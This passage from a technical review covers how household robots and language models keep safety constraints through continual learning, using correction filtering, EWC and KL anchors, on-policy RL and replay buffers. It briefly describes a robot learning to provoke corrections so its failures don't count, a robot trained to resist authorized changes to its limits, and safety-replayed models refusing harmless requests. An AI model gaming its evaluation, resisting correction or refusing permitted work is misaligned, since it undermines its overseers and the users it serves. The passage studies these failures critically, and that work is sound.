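
where ΔΦ is the change that the push made to the features and η is the step size. When *p* is 1 the robot learns in full, and when *p* is 0 it learns nothing.

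Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct, the new method left the robot closer to the desired behavior than ordinary learning did. The two methods didn't differ significantly in the other two tasks. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, although they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

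The method can infer the wrong preference with high confidence when two features are correlated. In a related experiment, some people who guided the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from a laptop, and the robot inferred that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a model with many possible explanations can fit almost any single correction. Their robot used a handful of features, while a vision-language-action model has billions of weights, so the method may detect much less in such a model.

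A correction can also be bad even when it fits the robot's model perfectly. If an owner pushes the arm to make it pass a child faster, the robot can correctly infer what the owner wants. The software should therefore check the register before it estimates *p*. It can block corrections that would loosen a fixed limit, send changes to a setting to the account holder for approval, and give the learner only corrections to free behavior. Praise needs the same check, because saying "well done" after the robot skips a pause can teach it to skip the pause again.

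Engineers should keep a record of blocked corrections, since repeated complaints about a limit may mean the limit is wrong. They should also count the outcome of the attempt that was corrected. Otherwise the robot might learn to provoke corrections so that its failures don't count, much as Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls.

### The case for letting values change

Some of the robot's rules should stay open to change after delivery. One family wants the robot to stay out of the bedroom, while another needs it there to help someone who can't get up. Some hazards arise only after delivery, such as when a baby is born or someone spills coffee. The maker's original limits may also be wrong. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested written rules for robots and found that automatic amendments could bring both human-written and machine-written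 rules into closer agreement with its safety benchmark. This suggests that first drafts can be improved, though agreement with a benchmark isn't the same as safety in a home.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled robot that people can give new limits by speaking to it. Someone might say, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the software marks it on the floor map. The software then recalculates the positions from which even the best steering could not keep the robot out of the forbidden area. A safety controller takes over before the robot reaches one of those positions.

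The team compared four versions of the robot in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area and one with an expensive rug. Only the version that combined spoken limits with the safety controller both avoided the furniture and obeyed the new limits. With the spoken limit but only the ordinary planner, the robot either collided with something or eventually drove over the rug. On a real robot, the full system also stayed out of an area marked with caution tape, but it took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for a robot that drove through the area.

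The forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size when the person said "floormat and weights", but about four times too large when they used the vaguer "exercise station". Recalculating the safe region took three seconds in one test, and a robot that received the command too late couldn't avoid the area completely, though it left as fast as it could. These were demonstrations in a few scenes, so they don't show how often the system would misunderstand people in ordinary homes.

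The most useful part of the design for preventing drift is its update rule:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t \cup B_t$$

Here *F* is the set of places the robot must avoid and *B* is the newly described area. Speech can add places to *F* but never remove them, so impatient feedback cannot lift a limit. But the robot would also keep avoiding a coffee spill after someone had cleaned it up, and after enough careless commands it might have nowhere left to drive. A practical system needs a way to remove limits, and someone must decide who may use it.

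### Who may change a value

A reasonable starting rule is that anyone present may stop the robot or add a temporary limit, but only an authorized person may remove a limit. Adding a limit can still be unsafe. A guest who tells the robot to stay out of the bedroom could keep it from bringing medicine to someone who needs it. Temporary limits should therefore expire, and the account holder should hear about them.

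The account holder shouldn't have unlimited authority either, because children and visitors share the risk, so the register lets the adult shorten the hallway pause to one second but not to zero. The maker's safety engineer should approve changes to limits that protect people who have no say in the settings, where the law allows such changes after sale. A voice command is weak proof of identity, so loosening a setting should require a login and leave a dated record.

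Eide and Holt would also make robots earn more autonomy. In their care-home example, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. This is weak evidence because a robot that needed intervention twice as often as permitted would still have about a 41% chance of passing, assuming interventions occur independently. They partly make up for this by suspending the permission after a minor injury or near miss. They also don't accept experience in institutions as evidence for private homes.

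Protecting values from drift must not make the robot resist people who have the authority to change them. If training rewards a robot for keeping its limits whatever anyone says, the robot may keep a mistaken limit after its maker has tried to correct it. Protecting the limits with access controls and tests outside the robot is safer than training the robot to defend them. The robot can report a concern, for example that the hallway is too narrow for a shorter pause, but it should then accept the authorized decision. It should always obey a command to stop.

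Engineers can test this by having a guest ask for a shorter pause and checking that nothing changes, then having the account holder ask for the same change and checking that the robot adopts it. A robot that passes only the first test is stable, but nobody can correct it.

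## Anchoring: keeping updates close to the tested version

When a household robot learns to load the dishwasher, its other behavior can change too. *Anchoring* limits these side effects by penalizing updates that make the robot differ from the tested reference version. Engineers can measure the difference in the robot's weights or in its behavior.

### Three kinds of penalty

The simplest anchor adds the squared distance between the new weights θ and the reference weights to the task loss:

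$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})^2$$

The constant λ sets how strongly the weights are held to their values in the reference version. This method requires only a saved copy of that version, but it holds every weight equally tightly, even those that don't affect whether the robot slows down near people. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) tested it on a network learning to recognize handwritten digits in a series of tasks, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network forgot much less of the first task, but it couldn't learn the second one properly.

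Their alternative, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), works like a set of springs with different stiffnesses:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})^2$$

Here F_i is the estimated importance of weight *i*, taken from the Fisher information matrix. Engineers run the reference version on examples of the old task, calculate how sensitive the log-probability of each answer is to that weight, then square these sensitivities and average them. With EWC, the network learned new digit tasks without losing the old ones, and a game-playing agent learned several Atari games in turn, whereas it never learned more than one without EWC. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks. EWC stores one extra number per weight. Once engineers have calculated these numbers,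 they can delete the old examples, which is useful if those examples are recordings of people's homes.

A *KL penalty* compares behavior instead of weights:

$$L(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The weights can change by any amount, as long as the robot still proposes much the same movements in the situations *s* used for the average. Training takes extra computing because the reference version has to run alongside the new one. This penalty roughly halved drift in two of Elcock and colleagues' language models.

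Those situations usually come from the new task. If nobody walked past while the robot was practicing with the dishwasher, the penalty doesn't directly limit how its behavior near people changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the usual KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent forgetting because of this mismatch, and that it should use situations from the old task instead. They also relate this penalty to EWC. For small parameter changes, the KL on old-task situations is approximately ½ Δθ<sup>⊤</sup>*F*Δθ, the same expression that Springer and colleagues use for damage to a constraint. EWC keeps only the diagonal of *F*, so it approximates a KL penalty on the old task with less computation.

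### One weight, two outcomes

Suppose the reference version has a weight *w* = 0, and training on the dishwasher alone would move it to 1, with a task loss of ½(*w* − 1)². EWC then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}$$

If strength times importance is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1. If the product is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.91, nearly as far as it would with no anchor.

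A large enough task loss can move a weight far from its tested value, even with a strong anchor. If the task loss were ten times as large, the first weight would end up at 10/(10 + 9), or about 0.53. A speed cap in the motor controller doesn't weaken as the task loss grows.

### Why a rare constraint can look unimportant

The importance F is an average over examples, so it depends on which examples engineers use. Suppose *w* affects the robot's behavior only when a child is nearby. The squared sensitivity is 9 in those scenes and zero in all others, and λ is 1. If one recording in 90 includes a child, the average importance is 0.1. Because this average is so low, the weight moves to 0.91, and the robot may stop slowing down near children.

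A KL penalty dilutes changes in rare behavior in the same way. If the probability of slowing for a child falls from 99% to 90%, the KL divergence in that situation is about 0.07, but averaged over 90 recordings it is less than 0.001.

The importance estimate can also be too low when the model is confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that in the last layer of an image classifier, the estimated importance of the weights behind a correct answer is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the classifier gives that answer. This is 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.0001 at 99%, so a firmly trained habit can look a hundred times less important than a weaker one. The low estimate is reasonable for tiny changes to those weights, which would hardly affect a confident answer, but an update may change them much more.

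Liu and Chang reverse the model's internal scores when they calculate importance, so that confident answers produce large values. This worked significantly better than standard EWC in their tests. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes the same problem in an engineering application. When the researchers calculated importance after training, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect, so they calculated it partway through training instead.

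Engineers could calculate importance separately for each fixed limit in a robot's register, using only scenes where that limit applies. In the example, this would restore the value of 9 and hold the weight at 0.1. It would help only with hazards that someone had thought to record.

### Resetting the anchor after every update

A robot that learns every week will have many versions, and engineers have to choose which one to use as the anchor. Suppose they always use the latest. With a product of 9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between *w* and 1:

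$$w_n = \frac{1 + 9w_{n-1}}{10} = 1 - 0.9^n$$

With the moving anchor, the weight is 0.1 after one update and 0.65 after ten. If the anchor stays fixed at the original version, the weight is still 0.1 after ten updates. The steps with the moving anchor shrink from 0.1 for the first update to less than 0.04 for the tenth, so the robot would seem to be stabilizing.

Some methods use both kinds of anchor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, train vision-language-action models with a rule that discourages each update from changing the probability of a movement too much relative to the latest version. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. The rule alone doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each update can raise a probability by a fifth, a movement that starts at 1% can reach about 6% after ten updates.

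The shape of the penalty also affects how far weights drift. Luo and colleagues' own method resets its anchor after every task, but it penalizes the absolute distance a weight moves instead of the squared distance. In the one-weight example, an absolute penalty of strength 0.9 also lets *w* move to 0.1 in the first update. There, the pull toward 1 is as strong as the penalty, so *w* stays at 0.1 in every later update, even though the anchor has moved.

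Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model on five tasks in turn, using a penalty to protect the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks. Average accuracy at the end was 67.3% with the absolute penalty, 57.4% with the squared penalty and 55.9% with no penalty. The squared penalty allowed small changes to many weights to add up.

It is safest to move the anchor only after a new version passes a full evaluation against the original limits. If each version only has to be no worse than last week's, small declines can add up without failing any evaluation.

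### An anchor can preserve bad behavior

Anchoring keeps whatever the reference version does, whether or not that includes a constraint. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using three simulated robot benchmarks and five random seeds for each method. The robot was a two-legged runner in one benchmark and a four-legged "ant" in another. Both were rewarded for moving forward quickly, with a cost for every time step above a speed limit. Every million steps, the simulation removed some of the robot's legs or restored them. In the third, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer while a coffee mug stood in the way, and the cost depended on how far it tipped the mug.

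The table compares four of the paper's methods. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Safe EWC adds EWC to PPO, along with a safety penalty that subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CPO builds the safety limit into each update but has no anchor. Forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of the range of scores. For the arm, it is the drop in success rate instead.

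| Method | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting | Arm: cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 | 112,210 | 0.44 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 0.01 | 130,253 | 0.37 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 | 25,014 | 0.07 | 14% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 | 68,818 | 0.56 | 85% |

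EWC alone did little for safety. Its safety cost on the runner was somewhat lower than plain PPO's, but the difference was well within the variation between runs, and its cost on the other two benchmarks was higher. This is what one would expect, because neither method trained the robot to obey the speed limit, so EWC was protecting the weights of a robot that already ran too fast.

Adding the safety penalty to the reward cut the runner's cost from 6,423 to 393. The researchers didn't test the same penalty without EWC, so it's unclear how much the anchor contributed. On the arm benchmark, Safe EWC succeeded in only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Its low forgetting score there is weak evidence that it retains what it learns, because it had learned little that it could forget.

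The team also tried adding the safety penalty directly to the training loss instead of the reward. The cost went back up to 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak. But every reported figure matches EWC alone to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. The simulator's cost is a recorded number, and adding it to the loss as a constant would not change the gradient or the update. Engineers can check for this mistake by making the penalty much larger and seeing whether the robot's behavior changes.

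Another variant, CF-EWC, gave less importance to weights that had been active during violations, so that training could change them more easily. Its cost on the runner was 6,294, barely lower than with EWC alone. Making unsafe habits easier to change isn't enough if the reward doesn't favor safe ones.

Coursey and colleagues assume that changes are abrupt and large, that the robot knows when they happen, and that constraints are soft, so violations are penalized but not forbidden. A home robot's brakes wear gradually, and the robot gets no signal for when to calculate new importance values. A soft limit on average cost is also too weak for a rule such as never handing a child a knife.

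### Why learning from its own attempts helps a model remember

Some training methods keep a model close to its old policy without an explicit anchor. One is *on-policy* reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from attempts its current version has just made rather than from someone else's answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on a three-billion-parameter language model and on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a can. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the models' old abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning and declined much more with supervised fine-tuning.

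Suppose a robot carrying a cup takes route A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work. On-policy learning increases the routes that succeed in proportion to how often the robot already takes them, so it ends up with B at 75% and C at 25%. Of all the policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If the robot instead imitates a person who always takes C, it also succeeds every time, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

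Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task with the original policy's probabilities as the starting point, predicts forgetting well. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where the importance-weighted distance that EWC penalizes explained only 58%. When they chose supervised training data to keep the model's probabilities as close as possible to the original policy's, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close rather than from using rewards.

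However, the closest successful policy may still break a constraint. If slow and fast deliveries both count as successes, on-policy learning doesn't favor the fast ones. But if a time limit makes the slow ones count as failures, the closest policy that always succeeds is one that never slows down for a child. On-policy learning can protect habits that don't affect the reward, but not habits that lower it.

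In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, which they measured partly with two safety test sets. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on the other tests by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and left the other tests about the same. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so they attribute the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data.

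They also found that supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Collective Experience Learning, the fleet method, is fairly similar because it imitates the robots' own recent successes. This may help it keep old skills, though the results come from language models.

The clearest robot evidence is also about skills. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used on-policy reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models on a series of simulated tasks, changing only the weights that LoRA adds. On one benchmark, final average success was 81.2%, and performance on earlier tasks had fallen by only 0.3 points. That drop grew to 78.7 points when they switched to supervised training, and to 40.9 when they trained all the weights while still using reinforcement learning, so reinforcement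 learning alone did not prevent forgetting. None of the tests measured whether a robot still obeyed a safety limit.

### Later tests are less reassuring

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models partly knew already, so they chose five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. A four-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after learning it, but 55.9% across all five at the end of training. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in this comparison, but a loss of 14 points would be serious if one of the tasks were stopping for people.

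*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) casts doubt on the explanation. It compares ways of training one model to imitate another and finds no consistent benefit from using the learner's own outputs. The learning rate had a much larger effect on forgetting. This fits the earlier contrast between Guo's and Bach's experiments on harmless data, where the higher learning rate came with far more damage. Lowering the learning rate is easy to try before adding an anchor, although it may also slow learning.

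An update's distance from the reference version can also be misleading. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two training runs changed the model's outputs by almost exactly the same amount, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance in one run and 95% in the other. A robot that has changed only slightly from its reference version therefore still needs a direct test of its constraints.

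*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty barely disturbs old behavior if the old and new behaviors are well separated. Passing a child slowly and delivering glasses quickly are not well separated, because the robot has to do both in the same hallway, so the proof does not cover this case.

### When the robot can no longer learn

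Too much protection causes the opposite failure, *loss of plasticity*, in which a system gradually becomes unable to learn new things. Anchors can cause this as they accumulate, since the original form of EWC adds a penalty for every earlier task. If each penalty has a product of 9 and an anchor near zero, the weight in the example can move to 0.1 after one earlier task but only to 1/91, or about 0.01, after ten. Coursey and colleagues make the same point about the growing penalty, which also becomes harder to balance against reward and safety.

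In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding EWC lowered final success from 81.2% to 66.1%, while replaying old demonstrations gave 80.2%. EWC didn't reduce forgetting, because there was almost none without it. An anchor can therefore slow a robot's learning without any benefit that a skills test can measure.

A common remedy is to let old importance values fade, as in online EWC, a version Liu and Chang describe. But a safety limit learned before release is among the oldest things a robot knows, so its protection fades too. If the importance shrinks by a tenth with each update, a product of 9 falls to about 0.9 after 22 updates, and the weight can then move to 0.53. Engineers could exempt the importance values for fixed limits and let the others fade.

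Loss of plasticity can also be a safety problem. A robot with worn brakes needs to start braking earlier. A strong anchor on its weights or motor commands would keep it braking at the old moment, so it would stop too late even though it stayed very close to its reference version.

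## Replay: rehearsing old skills and old constraints

With *replay*, a household robot learning to load the dishwasher also trains on old recordings of itself slowing down for people. Replay keeps training the old behavior directly, whereas an anchor limits how far the robot can change from its reference version.

Replay supplies the gradient that ordinary task training leaves out, that of C, the loss that is low when the robot slows near people. If L is the task loss and a share *r* of each update comes from stored examples of slowing, C changes by approximately

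$$\Delta C \approx -\eta\left[(1-r)\,\nabla C\cdot\nabla L + r\,\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2\right]$$

The second term always improves the slowing. Suppose ∇C has length 1 and ∇C·∇L = −0.25, so the two gradients conflict. The slowing then improves if *r* is above 0.2 and gets worse if it is below. When the robot already slows correctly, ∇C is close to zero, so replay has little effect until the slowing starts to get worse.

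### What to store and how to mix it in

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure that they tested on physical robot arms. After each task, their software stores a random selection of whole demonstrations in a *buffer* and discards some older ones, so that the buffer stays the same size and every task has an equal share. With 500 demonstrations per task and room for 100 in the buffer, the software keeps 100 from the first task initially, 50 after the second task and 20 after the fifth.

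During later training, each step trained on data from the replay buffer with probability 0.2 and on the new task otherwise. The team lengthened training from 4,000 to 5,000 steps per task, so the new task still got about 4,000.

The replay probability of 0.2 was a compromise. At 0.05, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21.1 points out of 100, and at 0.1 by 8.75. At 0.2 they rose by 1.5. At 0.5 they rose by 8.7, but the robot learned new tasks less well. Finding a good probability this way takes several training runs. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method for language models that sets it during a single run.

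The numbers in a stored recording have to keep representing the same movements. Robot software usually rescales movements to a standard range before training. If it recalculates the scale for every task, the same stored number can stand for a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got their best results by setting the scale on the first task and keeping it for all later ones.

Engineers should refresh the buffer when they change a limit or the hardware, and take new recordings only from versions that have passed a full evaluation. If the software kept refilling the buffer with recordings of the robot's latest deliveries, any drift would enter the buffer and the robot would rehearse it. Resetting an anchor after every update causes the same problem.

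### Simulated robots that forgot almost nothing

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) tested replay on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, and three small policies without robot pretraining each learned ten tasks, one after another.

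They measured forgetting by *negative backward transfer*. The researchers retest each task after every later round of training. If *s* is the success rate on a task just after the robot learns it, and *m* is the average of the later results, the score for that task is

$$\text{NBT} = s - m$$

If a robot succeeds at a task 90% of the time just after learning it, and 20% of the time on average in later tests, its forgetting score for that task is 0.70. The reported score is an average over tasks. A score of zero means no forgetting, and a negative score means old skills improved.

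| Model and task set | Plain sequential training | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |

EWC, the penalty on changes to important weights, barely helped. Replay almost eliminated forgetting, but it kept 1,000 recorded moments per task, or 15–20% of the total, and half of the training examples came from earlier tasks.

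The paper's tables don't really support its further claim that storing 2% is often enough for zero forgetting. With 100 moments stored per task, Pi0's forgetting scores ranged from 0.043 to 0.229 across the four task sets, and GR00T's from 0.117 to 0.525. Only Pi0's result on LIBERO-Object was within its normal variation of zero. Pretraining did help, since on three of the task sets the pretrained models averaged 0.12 and 0.18, while the small policies averaged 0.46 to 0.52. With 0.2% stored, every policy forgot nearly everything.

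On LIBERO-10, GR00T lost about three fifths of what it had learned, while one of the small policies lost nearly all of what it had learned. GR00T's forgetting score was still higher, at 0.525 compared with 0.382, because it had learned more to begin with. It succeeded 85% of the time after learning each task, compared with only 40% for the small policy.

### Physical arms and recovery demonstrations

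Zhu and colleagues used ten real tasks, five for one arm and five for two, including hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. Their measure runs to 100 and has the opposite sign, so negative numbers mean forgetting. Plain sequential training scored −81.0 on the one-armed tasks and −68.6 on the two-armed ones. With replay, the scores were +1.5 and +1.9, respectively.

They argue that simulations understate forgetting, because simulated tasks resemble one another and may have been in the models' pretraining data. Their own results show only a small gap. Plain training lowered performance by 69 to 81 points on the physical arms and by the equivalent of 56 to 76 points in simulation.

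The larger disagreement is about small buffers. On the physical arms, a 2% buffer was enough to prevent any average loss, and a 0.2% buffer led to a loss of only 9 points. But the percentages aren't comparable. At 0.2%, the simulated robots had ten isolated moments from each task, while Zhu's software always keeps at least one whole demonstration per task, which contains hundreds of moments at 30 images a second. The physical robots also learned five tasks instead of ten in this comparison, started from a newer model and got partial credit for unfinished tasks. No experiment has separated these explanations, but because keeping whole demonstrations may help, engineers have a reason to store the robot's whole pass by the child, from when it first sees the child until it is clear of them, instead of a few frames.

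When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks under the standard settings, the robot lost much of its two-armed skill. They suggest that one-armed training suppresses the idle arm's movements. Raising the replay probability to 0.3 and drawing two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones reduced the average loss to 2.7 points. A month of dishwasher recordings with nobody nearby could similarly suppress a robot's tendency to slow down near people, so replaying every behavior equally often may give a vulnerable one too little practice.

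Home robots will often learn from corrections, and *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested something close to that in simulation. When a robot seemed uncertain partway through a task, an expert demonstrated how to finish from there. The original policy succeeded in 59.8% of trials. Training on the new demonstrations alone lowered overall success to 28.4%, and success on the tasks they were meant to improve fell from 32.0% to 0.4%. Mixing them with all the old data raised overall success to 72.4%.

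EWC without old data reached 61.4% when combined with a very low learning rate. The low learning rate alone reached 62.8%, so adding EWC did not improve the result in this test.

Karli and Fitzgerald also tried replaying old data only for the tasks they wanted to improve. The success rate on the other tasks was 83.6%, compared with 90.0% when the replay covered all ten tasks. Replay protects what is in the buffer, but engineers shouldn't count on it to protect anything else.

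All of these robot results concern skills. Zhu's scoring deducts half a point for faults such as knocking over a bowl but does not measure safety separately. Karli and Fitzgerald list safety violations among the things future studies should measure.

### Replaying safety examples

The evidence on constraints comes from language models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 math problems. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The rate was 44.8% with EWC and 16.0% with MagMax, which merges the weights of the safety-trained and math-trained versions. Mixing 250 of the old safety examples into the math training reduced the rate to 0.5%, and math accuracy fell only from 24.8% to 22.0%.

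The replay method was *dark experience replay* (DER). It stores the safety-trained model's output scores for each example and trains the new version to reproduce them. A related method, A-GEM, uses the stored examples only to correct the update. If **g** is the task gradient and **c** the gradient on the safety examples, and the two conflict, it replaces **g** with

$$\mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{c}$$

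which is perpendicular to **c**. This also worked well on the math problems, with 0.9% unsafe answers.

The methods' results diverged when Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the new training data harmful. A-GEM's unsafe rate rose to 16.6%, perhaps because the projection blocks new damage without repairing any, while DER's rose to 2.3%. A third method stores no safety examples and keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to the old ones. Its unsafe rate held at 2.7%, but jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful, compared with 3.5% for DER. Training on harmful data is the nearest equivalent to a robot's owner praising it for rushing past a child, because the new data contradicts the constraint rather than omitting it.

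DER can also preserve bad behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three tasks in turn, mixing 500 stored examples with each task's 5,000. Their training loss was

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

where the second term trains the model on stored good answers, and the third, as in DER, trains it to match the original model's output scores. They tried each term alone and both together. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

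| Version | Mistral 7B: unsafe | Mistral 7B: harmless refused | Llama 3 8B: unsafe | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching kept each model roughly as it was, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Alssum's much better result with DER probably reflects a safer starting model. Training on stored answers made Mistral far safer, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. This problem didn't show up in the scores on the three tasks, which hardly differed between methods.

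The main buffer held 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested Mistral with equal numbers of each in two of the task orders, using both terms. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but unsafe answers rose by 1 to 6. A robot's buffer should likewise include recordings of a child in the hallway and of an empty hallway or a coat on a chair, or the robot may learn to move very slowly everywhere.

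Task order also affects safety. Without replay, training Llama on science questions first raised its unsafe rate to only 10.4%, but the rate averaged 47.7% when those questions came last. An update that would be harmless early in a robot's deployment may therefore do damage after the robot has learned other things.

### Filtering the new data instead

Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients weaken refusals the most, and used this finding to design a training method that needs no stored safety data. For each batch, the software discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradient of each remaining one, and trains only on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

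They trained models on four tasks in turn and averaged the results over the stages. With the filter, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training, 31.1% for a random selection of examples and 17.4% for EWC. With Llama 3.1 8B, the filter reduced the rate from 44.2% to 18.3%. The filter needed 51% more computation. The main comparison didn't include replay.

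Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, at 8.4% for Qwen, with slightly lower task scores. A filter like this could remove the recording of a fast delivery past a child. But it could also remove a correction about a hazard the robot has never encountered, because the correction would also produce a large gradient. Corrections that tighten a limit should therefore bypass the filter.

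### One child in a thousand deliveries

Random selection is a poor way to fill a buffer if the constraint rarely matters. Suppose a child is nearby in one of every 1,000 deliveries, and engineers store 1,000 deliveries at random. The buffer will contain one such case on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If three independent limits each come up this rarely, there is about a 75% chance that at least one is missing from the buffer. The buffer would have to hold about 3,000 deliveries to have a 95% chance of including even one case of a given limit. With only one case, the robot would keep rehearsing the same child in the same hallway.

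A *reserved quota* solves this. Engineers set aside, say, 100 of the buffer's 1,000 places for deliveries with a child nearby and fill the rest at random. If 20% of training examples come evenly from across the buffer, these cases make up 2% of all training. With only one such case in the buffer, the share would be 0.02%.

The quota for a fixed limit must not shrink as the robot learns more tasks. Under Zhu's equal-share rule, each task keeps a tenth of the buffer after ten tasks, and the share for a limit treated as just another task would shrink in the same way. Giving each fixed limit in the robot's register its own permanent quota makes more sense.

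Filling the quota with 100 natural cases requires about 100,000 deliveries, which would take a fleet of 100 robots 50 days at 20 deliveries per robot per day. Staging the scenes with a moving dummy is faster and lets engineers choose the angles, lighting and speeds.

Two studies of language models support reserved places. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) filled half of its safety sample with difficult requests that the original model had answered unsafely, and corrected the answers. Such requests were usually less than a tenth of the available examples, so random selection would have included few of them. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared ways of choosing 150 safety examples. Spreading them across types of harm and favoring clear refusals gave a harmfulness score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for random choice and 2.37 for no safety examples. This comparison doesn't separate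 the effects of the two criteria.

### Where replay falls short

Storage is manageable for now. Zhu's 4,000 demonstrations from four cameras take up 35 gigabytes, so 1,000 would need about 9 gigabytes. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced storage further by keeping partly processed features instead of images. With 50 samples per skill, this saved about 92 megabytes per task. Stored features can become outdated when the model that produced them changes, so the paper's software keeps only the early features and recomputes the later ones.

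On ten simulated tasks, the full method averaged 83.2% success, compared with 70.2% for ordinary replay and 7.8% for training without replay. Ordinary replay scored 0% on one of the ten tasks, so a robot could reach the same average while always failing at a safety-critical task such as stopping for a child.

Household privacy is a harder problem because the most useful recordings show children at home. A maker can use staged scenes or volunteers instead. Fang and colleagues avoided stored data by having each language model write its own harmful requests and answers, which they filtered and corrected. When these examples made up 10% of the training data, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers at an average rate of 0.58% after fine-tuning, compared with 6.28% without them. Using BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, instead raised the rate to 31.60%, so borrowed examples need checking first. The robot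 studies cited here didn't try generated safety examples.

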